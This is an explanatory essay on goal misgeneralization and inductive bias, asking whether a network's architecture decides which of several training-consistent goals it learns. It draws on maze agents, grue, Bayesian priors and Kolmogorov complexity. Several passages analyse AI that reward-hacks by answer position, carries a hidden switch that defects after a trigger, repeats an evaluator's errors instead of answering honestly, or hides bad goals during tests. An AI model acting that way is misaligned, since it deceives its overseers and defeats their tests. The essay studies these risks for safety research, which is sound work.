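# Does a network's architecture decide which goal it learns?

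## What training leaves open and what could settle it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network scores well on a collection of examples or practice runs. Usually, more than one goal would have led to the same score, yet the trained network still behaves in a definite way in new kinds of situations. Researchers want to know what determines that behaviour, and how much of it comes from the network's architecture, the structure a designer chooses before training starts.

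*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. If the cheese is always there during training, a mouse that heads for the cheese and a mouse that heads for the corner take the same steps and collect the same reward in every maze. If the cheese is then moved to the middle, the first mouse finds it and the second goes to the empty corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" are both training-consistent goals, meaning that either would produce the rewarded behaviour on all the training data.

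If the trained mouse runs skilfully to the empty corner, this is goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The definition requires competence, so *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) excludes an agent that got stuck when the image it received was flipped. The best-known real case comes from the video game CoinRun, but the problem also happens outside games. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes language models that were trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A, and that learned to choose by position.

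### The terms

A network's architecture consists of its layers, the connections between them, the activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) and the input encoding. A network that receives the maze as a picture has a different architecture from one that receives a list of coordinates, even if both steer the same mouse.

Initialization sets a network's starting weights, normally at random, with the draw controlled by a number called the seed. Two runs with different seeds start from different weights and may end up with different ones. The optimizer then changes the weights during training. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard optimizer, takes a small batch of examples, calculates which slight change to each weight would lower the error, and makes that change. Adam, a popular variant, also rescales the step for each weight separately.

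An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one solution over another when both fit the data equally well. Gordon and DesJardins quote an older definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. AISafety.info, a website of introductions to AI safety, gives the example of someone who records their energy level for a couple of days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines to predict the future. Real energy goes up and down, but the forecast falls for ever because the person used straight lines, which the data didn't require.

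A bias can set a hard limit on what a learner can express, or it can favor some solutions without ruling out others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that deep learning relies largely on the second kind, combining a very flexible set of possible solutions with a soft preference for the simpler ones that fit the data.

The prior over functions measures how strongly an architecture favors some functions over others. To find it, researchers draw a network's weights at random many times and, without any training, record which function the network computes each time, meaning which output it gives for each input. The share of draws that yield a function f is its prior probability, P(f).

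Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object, is one way to define "simpler". A short program can print "01" a million times, while a record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. (The exact length depends on the programming language.) If a learner's prior probability for a goal halved with every extra bit in the goal's description, a goal with a description ten bits shorter than its rival's would start out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable. Whether real networks have such a prior is an empirical question.

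### Why more of the same data cannot break the tie

Let g₁ and g₂ be two goals and D the training data. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal after training:

P(g₁|D) = P(D|g₁) P(g₁) / P(D)

and likewise for g₂. Divide one equation by the other, and P(D) drops out:

P(g₁|D) / P(g₂|D) = [P(D|g₁) / P(D|g₂)] × [P(g₁) / P(g₂)]

If both goals fit the data equally well, P(D|g₁) equals P(D|g₂), the first bracket is 1, and what remains is

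P(g₁|D) / P(g₂|D) = P(g₁) / P(g₂).

Training doesn't change the relative odds of goals that fit the training data equally well. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) likewise state in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* that, among functions that fit a fixed training set, all variation in the posterior comes from the prior.

In a toy version of the mouse example, the mouse can only go left or right. Its network has two inputs, one for the cheese and one for the corner, each +1 for "right" and −1 for "left". The network multiplies the cheese input by a weight w₁ and the corner input by a weight w₂, and the mouse goes right if the sum is positive. In training the two inputs always agree, so any network with w₁ + w₂ > 0 scores perfectly. When they disagree, the mouse follows the cheese if w₁ is larger and the corner if w₂ is larger.

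If both weights are drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero, a quarter of draws give a cheese-follower, a quarter give a corner-follower, and the other half fail the training mazes. The odds between the two goals are therefore even, both before and after training rules out the failures. If the corner input reads ±2 instead of ±1, the shares become about 15 percent cheese-followers and 35 percent corner-followers, or odds of roughly 2.4 to 1 for the corner. A thousand more mazes with the cheese in the corner would not change these odds, but one maze with the cheese elsewhere would rule out the corner-followers.

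In practice, training can leave the goal open even when the two goals earn only nearly equal rewards. Suppose that mazes which separate the two goals make up a share α of training, and that the training method accepts any policy (any rule for choosing moves) within ε of the best average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, the method will accept some policy that pursues the corner. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, pursuing the corner can reduce the reward by at most 1 in each separating maze, and so by at most α on average. The theorem doesn't establish whether training will find such a policy.

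### What else could break it

P(g) covers everything that affects the outcome apart from the data in D, so the identity does not show that the architecture alone decides which goal a network learns. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) traces a network's inductive bias to its architecture, initialization, optimizer, training procedure, early-stopping rule, regularization (penalties that keep weights small, for example) and choice of error measure.

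Real training adjusts weights with an optimizer instead of drawing them at random and keeping the draws that fit, and this can change which goal the toy network learns. With equal inputs, gradient descent adds the same amount to both weights at every step, so the gap between them never changes and the seed alone determines the goal. With the doubled corner input, each step adds twice as much to w₂ as to w₁. A network that starts from small weights and trains for long enough then almost always follows the corner, whereas random drawing would have left about 30 percent of the successful networks following the cheese.

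Researchers dispute how much this matters in realistic networks. Mingard and colleagues typically trained between ten thousand and a million networks per setting and compared how often training produced each function with that function's probability under random drawing. The two agreed closely across several architectures and variants of gradient descent, and the choice of optimizer made a small but measurable difference. They conclude that the optimizer is not the main source of inductive bias. But they counted two networks as having learned the same function if both gave the same labels to held-out items from standard datasets. Two training methods can agree on such items and still differ on inputs of a kind that did not occur in training, which is where a difference in goals would show up.

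The choice of optimizer matters more on tasks designed to distinguish between solutions. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), two-layer networks trained on the same clusters of points learned a straight-line boundary under gradient descent and a curved one under Adam. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) trained the same small network with different optimizers and measured accuracy on a rule that applied to only a tenth of the examples. Gradient descent with momentum reached 55.6 percent and Muon, a newer optimizer, reached 67.6. When they froze the weights attached to irrelevant background inputs, without changing the rule, its frequency or the network's layout, the figures rose to 84.9 and 84.4, eliminating Muon's lead. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that an optimizer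 is a source of inductive bias on a par with architecture, because a network's error has many low points and different update rules lead to different ones.

The random seed can also affect how a network generalizes. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times on the same data, with different seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test. On sentences with subject and object swapped ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor"), scores ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 percent. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in production-grade systems for images, medical data and language.

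Input encoding is part of the architecture as defined above, but a designer can change it without changing the layers, so an experiment has to vary it separately. *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks* (2026) does this with a memory network that sorts short utterances into 150 categories. When a random code replaced the word-based code for each utterance, the network memorized just as well, but its accuracy on new utterances fell from 0.584 to 0.008, about chance. An encoding can also make a solution impossible. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) describes a 1986 model that produced the past tense of English verbs from their sound. Because "break" and "brake" sound alike, no amount of training could have taught it both "broke" and "braked".

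Earlier training can also affect which goal a network learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach one coloured shape and then another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded. When the two targets shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. In terms of the identity, the result of the first stage is the prior for the second. A modern language model has already had a great deal of training when it reaches its last stage.

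### Three claims in one phrase

"The architecture decides" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The weak reading is that changing only the architecture changes which goal a network learns. Researchers could test this by training two architectures on the same data, chosen to fit more than one goal, with the same optimizer and many seeds each, until both do equally well in training. They would then test the networks in situations where the goals lead to different behavior, and count how many runs of each architecture pursue each goal. A single run of each would not be enough, and averages can mislead, because runs of the same network can differ sharply. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), runs of the same network on an addition task split into a group that succeeded on longer numbers and a group that failed. *Exact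 equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) measures skill rather than goals, but it also repeats its comparison across seeds, on a smaller scale. It compares a network with built-in rotational symmetry to an ordinary one over five independently trained pairs, and attributes the performance gap on unseen angles to architecture because the gap persisted across seeds.

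*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) is a closer model for an experiment that could settle the question. The researchers trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on strings of parentheses that fit two rules. They varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads per layer (the parts that relate positions in the string), the weight decay (a pull towards small weights) and the random seed. The number of layers, the weight decay and the seed all influenced which rule a network learned. Even in this setup it is hard to vary only the architecture, because an extra layer also adds weights.

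The comparative reading is that architecture explains more of the variation in learned goals than realistic changes of data do. Testing this requires a crossed design, with several architectures, several datasets, and several seeds for every combination of the two. The experimenter scores each trained network by, for example, how often it chooses the cheese over the corner, then splits the variance of the scores into parts due to architecture, data, particular pairings of the two, and seeds. The claim holds if the architecture part exceeds the data part. The result depends on which changes count as realistic, since including extreme cases can make either part look large. Neither of the big experiments above can test the claim, because Li and colleagues varied the networks but not the ambiguity of the data, and Brown and Young varied the training history of essentially one kind of network.

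On the strong reading, a network's architecture decides which goal it learns, whatever the training data. To test this, an experimenter fixes an architecture, finds the goal it usually learns, and searches for training data that produce the other one. A single success refutes the claim for that architecture. As a general thesis it is very probably false, since ordinary training on mazes with the cheese in many places is an obvious way to favour the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used methods that seek out the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible reward. Agents trained this way misgeneralized less often than agents trained on random mazes, but they still sometimes did. The strong reading holds where an architecture cannot express one of the candidate goals at all, as with "break" and "brake". A restricted version, that an architecture leads to the same goal for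 every dataset that leaves the two goals tied, deserves more attention. It could be tested by varying the size, colour and layout of the mazes while always keeping the cheese in the corner.

### Functions, policies and goals

Most of the available evidence is about functions rather than goals. A function maps inputs to outputs, such as images to labels. A policy is a function that maps an agent's situation to an action, or to probabilities of actions. A goal, in the formal sense Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, is a reward function, which assigns a number to each step from one situation to the next and so ranks policies as better or worse.

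One goal can be pursued through many policies, because two routes to the cheese may be equally short and a mouse can pursue the cheese clumsily. A single policy is also consistent with many goals. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) repeats an old observation that every policy is optimal if the reward is always zero, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that several reward functions typically remain possible even with unlimited data on behaviour. Shah and colleagues had an agent that earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was still bad at chopping, getting better at it served both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible".

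Shah and colleagues therefore count a goal as consistent with a model's behaviour if the behaviour achieves that goal well, whether or not the network represents the goal internally. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) similarly follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a goal is worth ascribing to a system to the extent that it helps predict what the system does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that no such measurement is objective, whether it starts from behaviour or from a network's internals. This objection is stronger against claims about what a network "really" wants than against a comparison of two named goals in a situation where they require different moves. Brown and Young's agents show that the predictive approach can work. For 89.7 percent of the held-out pairs of objects, a single score per object, fitted to some of an agent's other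 choices, correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

If each function pursues only one of the candidate goals, a goal's prior probability is the sum of P(f) over all the functions that pursue it. Suppose one function pursues the cheese and has probability 8 in some small unit, while twenty other functions pursue the corner with probability 1 each. The most probable function pursues the cheese, but the corner is the more probable goal, by 20 to 8. A finding that networks favour simple functions therefore bears on goals only once someone has worked out which functions pursue each goal and how many there are.

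## The grue argument that data alone cannot single out a goal

A mouse that has only found cheese in the corner is in much the same position as a person who has only seen green emeralds. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why that person should expect the next emerald to be green, and he invented the word "grue" to show how hard the question is. Given some future time t, a thing is grue if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so each is an instance of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the first generalization implies that the first new emerald dug up after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

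Goodman called this the new riddle of induction. The old riddle, which goes back to David Hume, was how to justify reasoning from the past to the future. Goodman's riddle remains even if we accept such reasoning, because the future can resemble the past in one respect only by differing from it in another.

An emerald can be grue without ever changing colour. Chow, in *Goodman's original definition of grue*, collects the wording from several editions of Goodman's book and points out that the definition depends on when people examine a thing. In a world where all emeralds are grue, people happen to dig up the green ones first. Similarly, a machine with a grue-like goal can keep the same weights throughout, while the function they compute produces good behaviour in every situation that occurred in training and different behaviour in other situations. Goodman also invented "emerose", a word for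 emeralds examined before t and roses examined later, so the same construction works on the object of a rule as well as on its properties. A mouse could likewise have a single target that is cheese in the training mazes and something else everywhere else.

### Why "grue" is not simply the odd one out

Whether a colour word's definition mentions a time depends on which words are taken as basic. Goodman showed this in answer to the objection that "grue" mentions a time and "green" does not. He introduced a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before t and green otherwise. If grue and bleen are the basic words, a thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. "Green" then has a time in its definition, and a person who grew up with this vocabulary would find our colour words contrived.

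The same symmetry appears when a learner starts from probabilities. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, works through the smallest possible case, two emeralds that can each be green (G) or blue (B). There are four possible sequences: GG, GB, BG and BB. A learner who doesn't know how many emeralds are green might give a third of the probability to "both", a third to "neither" and a third to "one of each", and split the last third evenly between GB and BG. If the first emerald turns out green, then

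P(second green | first green) = P(GG) / [P(GG) + P(GB)] = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3.

One green emerald has raised the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3, as one would hope.

Another learner reasons the same way about how many emeralds are grue, where the first emerald is grue if it is green and the second is grue if it is blue. Both emeralds are grue in the sequence GB and neither is in BG, so these sequences get probability 1/3 each. GG and BB each contain one grue emerald, so they get 1/6 each. After the same observation of a green first emerald, the probability that the second is green is (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3, so this learner expects it to be blue.

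| | Prior favouring uniform colour | Prior favouring uniform grue | All sequences equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| GB | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| BG | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| BB | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Chance that the second is green, given that the first is | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

More data of the same kind make the two learners disagree more. Suppose the first 98 emeralds are all green and the switch comes after the 98th. By the same reasoning, the first learner gives the next emerald a 99 in 100 chance of being green. The second gives it a 99 in 100 chance of being grue, and so a 1 in 100 chance of being green.

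A learner that starts from the seemingly neutral last column of the table never learns anything. As Neth notes, after 99 green emeralds it still gives the hundredth an even chance of being blue. So any learner that does learn must favor some sequences over others before it sees any data.

Statisticians call observations exchangeable if their order makes no difference to their probability, but requiring exchangeability is not enough to choose between the grue prior and the ordinary one. With two emeralds, the grue prior meets the requirement, since GB and BG are equally probable. With three emeralds and a switch after the first, it doesn't, because GBB has a probability of 1/4 and BBG only 1/12. But a grue speaker can require exchangeability for sequences of grue and bleen instead, and then the ordinary prior doesn't meet the requirement. Neth considers breaking this deadlock by appealing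 to how people collect emeralds. If they pick them at random, and colour has nothing to do with when they pick, ordinary exchangeability is the right model. That is a substantive assumption about the world, and a strict subjectivist can decline to make it.

Exchangeability would also be too strict for a learner that has to acquire goals. A learner with an exchangeable prior never learns a simple alternating pattern such as GBGBGB, because its predictions depend only on how many of each colour have appeared. Useful behaviour often requires switching between responses. A driver has to go at green and stop at red, so a learner that could not represent a switch could not learn to drive.

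### A goal with a switch in it

The counterpart of grue for a trained model is a goal such as "follow instructions until condition C, then do X". If C never occurs in training, this goal produces the same behaviour there as plain "follow instructions", so both are consistent with the training data.

In English the goal with the switch is longer, since it contains the plain goal plus a condition and an alternative. This makes it less probable if the learner's prior penalizes length. Suppose again that each extra bit halves a goal's prior probability, and that C is one particular minute within some two-year period. There are about a million such minutes, so specifying one takes about 20 bits and makes each dated goal about a million times less probable. But there are also about a million dated goals, so this factor cancels when their probabilities are added together. That leaves only the bits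 needed to specify that there is a switch and an X. If this takes ten bits, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of plain instruction-following over all the dated versions combined, for a given X. If it takes two bits, the odds are 4 to 1.

The size of the fixed penalty depends on the language of description, and Goodman's trick works here too. Let "obex" mean following instructions before C and doing X afterwards, and let "xob" mean the reverse. In a language where those two words are primitives, following instructions throughout is defined as obexing before C and xobbing afterwards.

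How complex a goal is for a network depends on what the network must contain to pursue it, not on how the goal is worded in English or obex-language. To pursue the goal with the switch, a network needs a part that detects C, a part that produces X, and a connection that lets the detector override its usual behaviour. A network that receives no information bearing on C cannot have the goal. One that has learned to predict large amounts of text may already have the first two parts, since text is full of dates and of people who stop obeying, and would need only the override. Weight decay works against an override that never fires in training, because it shrinks connections that don't improve the score. Whether the goal with the switch is much more complex than the one without it therefore depends on the network, on C and on what the network has already learned.

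### Entrenchment and natural kinds

Goodman's own solution relied on past usage. People have used "green" in successful and unsuccessful predictions for thousands of years, and hardly anyone has used "grue" that way, so he called "green" better entrenched. When two generalizations fit the evidence equally well but conflict, he favored the one with the better entrenched words. This describes how people choose but gives no reason to think their choices will turn out well. Goodman did not expect to find such a reason, because he thought the rules of induction could only be justified by their fit with accepted practice.

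A randomly initialized network has no record of past predictions, so nothing is entrenched for it until it has had some training. Brown and Young trained maze agents in two stages, and the agents kept preferences from the first stage through the second, roughly as Goodman would predict.

In the 1960s, W. V. Quine argued that the preference comes from something more basic than language. A learner needs a standard of similarity before it can learn from any example. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his phrase for the human version, "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds". Green emeralds resemble one another, while a green one and a blue one count as alike only to someone who cares when they were examined. To explain why the innate standard works as well as it does, Quine suggested, in a passage reprinted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), that natural selection produced it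 to the extent that it fits regularities in nature. He added that people later revise it, and that science eventually replaces the animal sense of similarity with something more objective.

Networks have no ancestors, though architectures go through a kind of selection because researchers keep the ones that perform well. But researchers mostly test them on new examples of the same kind as the training data, where the competing goals lead to the same behaviour. So even if Quine's explanation works for people and colours, it gives little reason to expect a successful architecture to favour the goal its designers intended.

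A more serious limitation of both answers is that they were built to exclude contrived alternatives, and many real cases of goal misgeneralization involve none. "Cheese" and "corner" are both long-established words, and neither goal contains a switch like the one in "grue", so Goodman's and Quine's answers don't predict whether the mouse will go to the cheese or the corner.

### What changes when the learner is a physical device

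*Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), a file kept under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, lists Quine's problem among those that AI should evade rather than solve. Anyone who builds a learning machine evades it, knowingly or not, because the machine must receive its inputs in some particular form.

We can show the effect of this by giving the two-input network from the mouse example different inputs. The instruction input s is +1 for "go right" and −1 for "go left". The condition input c is +1 until C occurs and −1 afterwards. As before, the network goes right if the weighted sum, now w₁s + w₂c, is positive. During training c is always +1, and the network obeys every instruction only if w₁ is greater than the absolute value of w₂. Any such network will also obey after C, because changing the sign of c doesn't change the size of w₂c, so w₁s still determines the sign of the sum.

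If the first input is u = s × c instead of s, training is exactly the same calculation and produces the same weights, because u equals s before C. After C, u has the opposite sign from s. The network still follows u, so it does the opposite of what it is told. No choice of weights makes a network that receives s obey before C and disobey after it, and none makes a network that receives u always obey.

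The symmetry Goodman found between two vocabularies does not carry over to a single machine, which has only one of the two encodings. The encodings arguably also differ physically. An ordinary colour sensor responds to the wavelength of light. A grue sensor would also need a clock, and someone who took both devices apart would find the extra component. A grue speaker could redescribe the clock, but to keep the two devices looking alike, they would also have to redescribe wavelengths, gears and the rest of physics. It is then unclear whether grue speakers and green speakers still disagree about anything.

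This reply does break the tie, but it does so by using a fact about the learner. The two versions of the toy network are trained on the same instructions and the same correct moves, so only someone who knows how the inputs are wired can tell which network will obey after C. In a deep network, the later layers matter too, because each computes new features from the layer before, and a switch that is hard to express in pixels or words may be easy to express in those features.

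### What the theorems prove

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define the grue situation. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives U and Ũ if, on every training distribution, the two have the same set of optimal policies. The mazes with the cheese in the corner are ambiguous in this sense. The definition is stricter than requiring both objectives to fit the observed behaviour, and it excludes the reward that is always zero.

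They then prove a lemma about goal misgeneralization. Suppose Ũ diverges substantially from U, meaning that in some situation outside training, every policy that is best for Ũ is very bad for U. If the training method might output any agent that is optimal on the training distributions, then it might output one that misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that pursues Ũ optimally everywhere. Because the environment is ambiguous, this agent's policies in training are also optimal for U, so the method might output it. In the situation where U and Ũ diverge, its policy is very bad for U.

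The paper's main subject is honesty. Developers would like an AI system to report what it believes, including about things they cannot check, and they train it by rewarding answers that an evaluator judges correct. An agent might learn to give its own best guess or the answer the evaluator would give. If the evaluator is right throughout training but wrong in some situation outside it, the environment is ambiguous between these objectives, and the lemma applies. The paper's example is a model that labels code as correct or faulty. A human engineer's labels may all be accurate in training, but when code has faults too subtle for the engineer to spot, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" lead to different labels.

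If the evaluator already makes predictable mistakes during training, Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions on the task, every agent that is fully optimal in training will repeat those mistakes, because doing so earns more reward than answering honestly. In this case the data favor the wrong goal over the intended one, and no architecture that can reach the optimum could prevent this.

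The ambiguous case is different because its theorem assumes the training method is indifferent between all the agents that are optimal in training. The paper's abstract omits this condition from its claim that no training strategy based only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. The paper defines an indifferent method as one that, for all the developers know, could produce either agent, so the theorem does not establish how often each would result. If developers used an architecture they knew always led to honest agents, their method would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply. The theorem therefore shows that the data cannot guarantee an honest agent, but not whether architecture affects which agent results.

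But suppose tests could cover every situation, leaving no hidden switch. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined this case in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They were writing about people, whose behaviour reflects both what they want and how badly they sometimes pursue it. An observer who knows a person's complete policy π tries to separate it into a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns a reward into behaviour, mistakes included. A pair fits if applying p to R yields π.

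Far too many pairs of planner and reward fit the policy π. A perfectly rational planner fits if the reward is for doing whatever π does. A perfectly anti-rational planner, which always does the worst thing by its reward, fits with the negative of that reward. A planner that ignores its reward and always produces π fits with any reward, including zero.

Preferring simple explanations does not remove these absurd pairs. Let K stand for Kolmogorov complexity. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute π from it with a short program, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ for some constant c₁. Each of the absurd pairs, in turn, needs only a description of π and a few lines of extra code, so its complexity is at most K(π) + c₂. Putting the two together,

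K(absurd pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂

for every pair (p, R) that fits. The sensible account of a person can therefore be simpler than the absurd ones by no more than a constant, whose size depends on the reference machine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it will usually be more complex, since it separates wants from mistakes and π alone contains no such division. They conclude that the observer has to bring in assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that no amount of observation can supply these.

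The theorem is less of a problem than it sounds for the question of which goal a network learns. An observer with the complete policy already knows where the mouse will go in every maze, and can compare "cheese" with "corner" by checking which of them the mouse reaches. The definition of goal misgeneralization also requires competence, which excludes the anti-rational planner and the one that ignores its reward. The definition still allows a reward for doing whatever π does, but that reward adds no predictions beyond π itself. The theorem matters more for predicting what a network would do if it became more capable or planned differently, because those predictions depend on how the policy is divided into planner and reward.

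### From "many functions fit" to "we cannot know"

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, Arvan (2025) uses grue to argue that we cannot reliably align AI systems, meaning get them to act on human values. Arvan argues that a large language model could learn a practically infinite number of functions, while tests can cover only a tiny part of the situations it may meet. For example, a model could learn to tell humans the truth, or to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie. All evidence from before that moment fits both functions, so no research could have shown which one the model had learned. That date passed without any such event, but the argument works with any later date. Arvan holds that looking inside the network doesn't help, since researchers would still be generalizing from a limited set of observations.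 Arvan also concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because infinitely more misaligned functions than aligned ones always fit the evidence.

This is partly right, because no finite set of behavioural tests can rule out every possible switch, and developers who treat a clean test record as proof are mistaken. Friedl and colleagues' lemma is a precise version of this point.

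The argument fails when it moves from the number of functions to their probability. The number of functions of each kind that fit the data gives the probability of that kind only if all the functions start out equally probable. That is the assumption in the last column of the emerald table, where nothing can be learned from any evidence. It would also make it overwhelmingly probable that the next emerald is not green, or that a chatbot which has written grammatical English for three years will stop doing so tomorrow. Nor can infinitely many functions each have the same positive probability, because the total would exceed 1. Their probabilities have to shrink along the list, and the sum can be small. If the misaligned functions have probabilities of 1/2,000, 1/4,000, 1/8,000 and so on, the total is 1/1,000. With different probabilities it could equally well be 999/1,000, and the number of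 functions doesn't determine which total is correct.

Arvan also relies on induction in proposing a remedy, which is to police AI systems and give them incentives, as societies do with people. All the evidence that incentives work comes from the past, and it fits "incentives deter misbehaviour until t" just as well. This evidence is therefore worthless too if the grue argument makes safety tests worthless.

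A better version of the argument is based on motives instead of counting. Arvan points out that a model with bad goals and some skill at strategy, unlike an emerald, would have a reason to hide those goals during tests. Such a model is then about as likely to behave well in tests as an honest one, so good behaviour barely changes the odds between them. But the argument doesn't establish what the odds were before the tests. Estimating those requires experiments on what networks of a given kind tend to learn from ambiguous data. The objection that networks may generalize one way until t and another way afterwards applies to every experiment in every science.

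Arvan also raises a difficulty with such experiments that does not depend on the grue argument. No language model has ever had power over humanity, and a simulation of that power may differ from the real thing in ways the model can detect. Inferring what a model would do with real power from what small agents do in mazes is a long extrapolation.

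## The invariance theorem and its critics

Words like "grue" and "obex" cause trouble because the length of a description depends on the language. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov independently proved a theorem that limits this dependence. It shows that description lengths in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, no matter how complicated the thing described is. If that number were always small, we could rank the goals consistent with training by simplicity without first choosing a language.

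### The theorem and Solomonoff's prior

A universal machine is a computer that can imitate every other computer. More exactly, U is universal if for every machine V there is a string v such that U, given v followed by any program p, does whatever V does with p alone. The string v is an interpreter, which lets U run programs written for V. Let K_U(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of x, measured by programs for U. The invariance theorem is that for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

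K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

To prove it, take a shortest program p for x on V, which has K_V(x) bits. Given v followed by p, U outputs x. This combined program has |v| + K_V(x) bits, so U's shortest program for x is at most that long. The interpreter v is the same for every x, so c = |v| works. Swapping U and V gives the inequality in the other direction, with its own constant d. Müller gives much the same proof in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*.

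Solomonoff turned program lengths into probabilities by imagining a universal machine that receives coin flips as its program. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, defines the prior this way. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the probability that U outputs x is the sum over all programs that produce it:

P_U(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all p with U(p) = x.

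These probabilities must not add up to more than 1, so no program may be the beginning of another. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves that this condition is enough by giving each program the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with it. A program of n bits gets an interval of length 2⁻ⁿ, and the intervals don't overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1.

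Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the formula favours outputs with short programs and outputs with many programs. For this kind of machine, though, P_U(x) equals 2^(−K_U(x)) up to a constant factor, so the length of the shortest program gives a fair idea of the probability.

### A machine built to favour one goal

Suppose goal A's shortest description on machine U takes 40 bits and goal B's takes 60. A is then favoured over B by 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. Now suppose a second machine, V, outputs B when its program is "0". When its program is "1" followed by p, V does whatever U does with p.

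| | On U | On V |
|---|---|---|
| Length of goal A | 40 bits | 41 bits |
| Length of goal B | 60 bits | 1 bit |
| Odds | 2²⁰ to 1 for A | 2⁴⁰ to 1 for B |

V is a universal machine, since it can run any program for U with one extra bit, but it favours B by about a trillion to one.

The theorem still holds. One constant is 1, because of the extra bit. The other is the length of an interpreter that lets U run V's programs. It must be at least 59, because with a shorter interpreter, followed by "0", U could produce B in fewer than the 60 bits it needs. Switching machines can change the difference in length between two goals by up to the sum of the two constants. Here it changes by 60 bits, from 20 in favour of A to 40 in favour of B.

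The trick isn't limited to 60 bits. Müller applies it to a string of a million coin tosses, whose probability jumps from about 2^(−1,000,000) to more than a half. Because V assigns half of its total probability to B, it must halve the probability of everything else. No machine can make every goal simple, because at most 2ⁿ different outputs can have programs of n bits or fewer. But reversing the ranking of two goals takes only one short code.

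The theorem applies equally to all universal machines, so it gives no reason to prefer U to V, even though V is obviously rigged, just as "grue" is obviously an odd word.

### Why the prior does not wash out

Defenders of Solomonoff's prior usually answer that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate, and they can support this with an error bound. Suppose a program of K bits produces the data, which are a sequence of bits. To predict the next bit, the learner uses the probability that the machine's output begins with the bits seen so far, followed by a 0 or a 1. The program alone contributes 2^(−K) to the probability of the true sequence, however long it gets, so that probability never falls below 2^(−K). It is also the product of the probabilities the learner gave to each bit as it arrived. Whenever the learner predicts the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability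 of at most 1/2, so the product at least halves. The learner can therefore make at most K wrong predictions.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that, by the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. If a sequence has a 40-bit program on U, a learner makes at most 40 errors on it with U and at most 41 with V. Neth also uses a classic theorem in statistics to show that any two Solomonoff priors almost surely converge in their predictions about all future observations as they are updated on the same data, because they assign probability zero to the same events.

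This doesn't help with goals that fit all the training data, because training does not change their relative odds from the prior. A learner using V still favours B by 2⁴⁰ to 1 after a billion mazes that fit both goals.

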